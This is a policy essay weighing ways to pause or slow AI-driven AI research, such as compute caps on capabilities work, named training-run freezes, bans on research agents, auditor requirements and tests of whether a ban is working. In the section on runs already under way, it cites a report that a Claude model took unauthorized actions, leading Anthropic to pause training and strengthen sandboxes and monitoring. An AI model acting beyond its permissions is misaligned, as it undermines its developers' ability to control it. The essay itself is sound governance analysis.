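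Hubinger's approach has the advantage that a block based on risk assessment can end early for a model that passes and continue for one that fails, whereas a cap restricts research by safe and unsafe models alike. Lifland objects that nobody can yet assess these risks well enough, so decisions to block a model will depend on contested judgments. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies. For now, Lifland seems right to rely on a cap or a fixed wait, since either still works when the risk assessment is wrong.

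*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lends some support to MIRI's case for limiting research as well as training. Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress much.

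Even with this doubling, a percentage cap loosens over time because fleets grow faster. If a company's chips double every six months, as Gan assumes, the cap allows 16 times as much research compute after two years, while an innovation of this kind needs only four times as much. The company would then have enough compute for four times as many such innovations. This is another reason to state a cap as a fixed amount, or to lower the percentage on a schedule.

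### Which rule could pass

Leicht distinguishes three ways to pace AI development. Input limits give it fewer resources, safety gates hold it back until a model meets a standard, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. A cap on research compute is an input limit. Such limits are fairly easy to game, but they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to serving users. The investor David Sacks, who doubts that recursive self-improvement will happen, also wants companies to spend more on products and less on a process they may not control.

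A training freeze has fewer natural allies, because the company has to give up its next product. A freeze that ends when the company meets a standard is a safety gate, which is how Anthropic presented its own delay. Leicht would combine all three types in sequence and prepare them now. Without that preparation, Leicht expects frightened politicians to choose something blunter, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning the release of new models. Companies that dislike regulation therefore have a reason to support a moderate rule early.

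Opponents of a pause say it would let China catch up. Writing for Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This reply supports a research cap better than a long, complete halt, because a company can use its compute advantage only if it is still allowed to do research.

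### A company that acts alone

A company can also pause without waiting for a law. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of the policy. In Irving's version, the company stops its frontier training runs and possibly its small-scale capabilities research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses.

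The last condition matters a great deal. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley describes a hypothetical company that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it keeps going and 60% if a rival gets there instead. On those figures, stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely.

Suppose the chance would rise to 95% if everyone stopped. A company that stops for good then needs a 57% chance that its rivals will follow for stopping to be worthwhile. If it would instead resume when they don't follow, and the lost weeks would lower its own chance only from 80% to 78%, it needs just a 12% chance that they will follow.

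The 95% and 78% figures are assumptions, and a rival has less reason to stop if it expects the company to resume soon. Still, the example shows why Irving's proposal is much easier to accept than a permanent halt. Irving also doubts that companies would be any more willing to promise to stop if others stop, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

Only one of Irving's two versions, the one that covers small-scale research, would pause most AI-driven research. The other is a training freeze, and whether that is enough depends on what the company's existing models can do.

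### When the next model might run research alone

In the first case, today's models make researchers faster but still need people to choose problems and judge results, and their successor might not need that help. The public evidence from late 2026 fits this case best. In Epoch AI's test, neither of the two models unfamiliar with the training method developed by humans achieved more than 15% of that method's gain. The companies' unreleased models may be more capable.

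While people still direct the research, a regulator should start with a training freeze. Halving the agents' compute would slow research by about a quarter at most, and the company could still train the successor model that people are worried about. A waiting period would delay that model's use in research, but its weights would already exist and someone could steal them.

The freeze has to cover large reinforcement-learning runs, because a developer might reach the dangerous level by post-training a model it already has. The regulator should add a capability ceiling at the level of the best model now doing research. If a small permitted update turned out better than expected, the developer could sell it but not use it for AI research. For a freeze of more than a few months, the regulator should also limit pretraining experiments so that developers accumulate fewer unused methods.

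The clearest warning sign would be agents that need less and less supervision without a new base model. In August, by Anthropic's figure, AI completed about a quarter of research work with only high-level human supervision. If that share rose to more than half during a freeze, the company would be moving toward fully automated AI research through post-training and better software, and the regulator should switch to the rules for the second case.

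The freeze could also prove unnecessary. When a run stops, the regulator can have outside testers briefly post-train a saved copy of the model and test it on open research problems. If several companies' copies do no better than the models already in use, a waiting period would probably be enough.

### When today's models already can

In the second case, existing agents can choose problems, run experiments and build on the results without people. A training freeze would not stop them. A waiting period for new models would also do little, because the older models it permits can already do the research.

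The regulator should start by switching off all the research agents for a limited time, because a full ban is easier to check than a small allowance. A softer version would let researchers keep using models more than nine months old. In December, for example, they would lose everything trained since March and have only the help they had before then.

The ban would also stop useful safety work such as Anthropic's April project. The regulator could allow projects like that on a short list of separate servers if the company publishes the code and the agents' transcripts.

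A training freeze should begin on the same day as a ban on AI research agents. Otherwise, the company could use the agents' chips to train a successor from findings it already has, and that successor would be better at research than the current agents when the ban ended.

The agents should return only under a broad compute cap that includes experiments, because a limit on agents alone would have little effect once labour is plentiful. The broad cap is also safer if Tadepalli is right about how much of the speed-up came from extra research compute.

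A test can show within a few months whether the ban is working. Each company trains the same small model to the same pretraining loss twice, two months apart, using its best methods each time. If better methods were halving the compute needed every 3.2 months before the ban, and that pace continued, the second run would need 35% less compute than the first. If the ban has halved the pace, the second run would need 19% less. The first run should wait until the company has used up the agents' earlier findings. Otherwise, the test will understate the ban's effect.

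A fall close to 35% would mean the company is still running agents somewhere, or that people and experiments matter more than the regulator thought. Either way, the next step is to cut experiment compute immediately instead of waiting for the full cap.

### When the regulator has few auditors

Checking a broad cap takes many people. The disclosures Dean and Larsen propose would describe 30 sampled projects from each company every two weeks. If there are five companies and each project takes an auditor two days, checking the 150 sampled projects alone would take 30 full-time auditors.

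A regulator with five or ten people should start with a freeze on named training runs. Each large developer lists its current and planned runs, an executive signs the list and faces penalties if it is false, and the regulator forbids those runs by name. This avoids any argument about thresholds. Hundreds of employees may know about a successor run, so protecting whistleblowers can make up for some of the inspections that such a small regulator can't carry out.

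A freeze that names specific training runs is a weak long-term rule, because a large company can finish an unlisted run within days. While the freeze is in place, the regulator should hire auditors and have companies start logging their workloads.

If today's models can already run research, a regulator this small has little choice but to require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers for a few weeks, as Lifland and colleagues suggest. The order would be too disruptive to keep in place for long.

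This rule would be failing if a model appeared that was clearly better than its predecessor and did not come from any listed run. A gain during the freeze as large as the 4.5 points between Anthropic's September and November models would mean that either the list is incomplete or post-training produced the gain. In both cases, the regulator cannot see enough to rely on this rule and should move to the customers-only order until it can.

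### What can start within days

A government that already has the legal authority, or a company acting alone, can stop named runs and switch off agents almost at once. Doing so requires lists, signatures and penalties, but no definition of capabilities research. A compute cap takes longer because it needs records first. Dean and Larsen's plan, published on 17 November, would start a cap in January. That leaves about six weeks, enough for three fortnightly reports, which is tight even for companies that want the cap to work.

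| When | Rule | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Stop named training runs; switch off research agents if they can work alone | Legal authority, signed lists of runs and servers |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | Waiting period or ceiling for models that do research | Filed hashes, access to internal servers |
| From week 6 at the earliest | Fixed cap on capabilities R&D compute | Workload logs, chip ratios, classification by purpose, auditors |
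| After the cap has held for several reports | Training resumes in steps, with a waiting period for each new model | Agreed size for each step, tests of each model |

Lifland considers verified compute records necessary for nearly every restriction. Until companies have them, the early rules depend partly on trust, so companies should start logging their compute use on the first day, even though the compute cap comes later.

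A regulator can decide how to divide the compute before it knows which safety methods will work. In Gan's simulation, committing to fixed shares this early makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is a reason to define safety research before giving companies any exemption for it.

### Runs already under way

Developers save copies of the weights during a training run, so stopping it usually loses only the work since the last copy. Companies already interrupt training for safety reasons. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the closed systems in which models practise. It also moved staff to security work and set exit criteria for each reassigned team. Parrack counts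 forced pauses among the setbacks that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

annawang would let a run continue and bar only the use of its results, which is reasonable for a permanent waiting period. In an emergency freeze, the developer should instead stop at the next saved copy, file its hash and leave it unused except for the outside tests. The chips should then go to customers, not to experiments.

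The order should take effect on the day it is announced. With a month's notice, a company with 100,000 chips could start and finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP before the freeze began.

Even an immediate freeze affects companies unequally. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks of the freeze on post-training anyway. A pretraining freeze would barely delay a company in that position, but it would delay a rival halfway through a run by the full six weeks. To slow every company, the freeze must therefore either last longer than a normal round of post-training or cover post-training too.

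A long freeze may make the saved copy worthless to its developer. If better methods halve the compute needed every 3.2 months, then after a freeze of that length, a new run needs no more compute than finishing an old one that was stopped halfway. Some methods, such as a new architecture, require a fresh start, so the company may well prefer one. The regulator should treat it as a new run, with its own place in the schedule, and not as the continuation of a run that began before the freeze.
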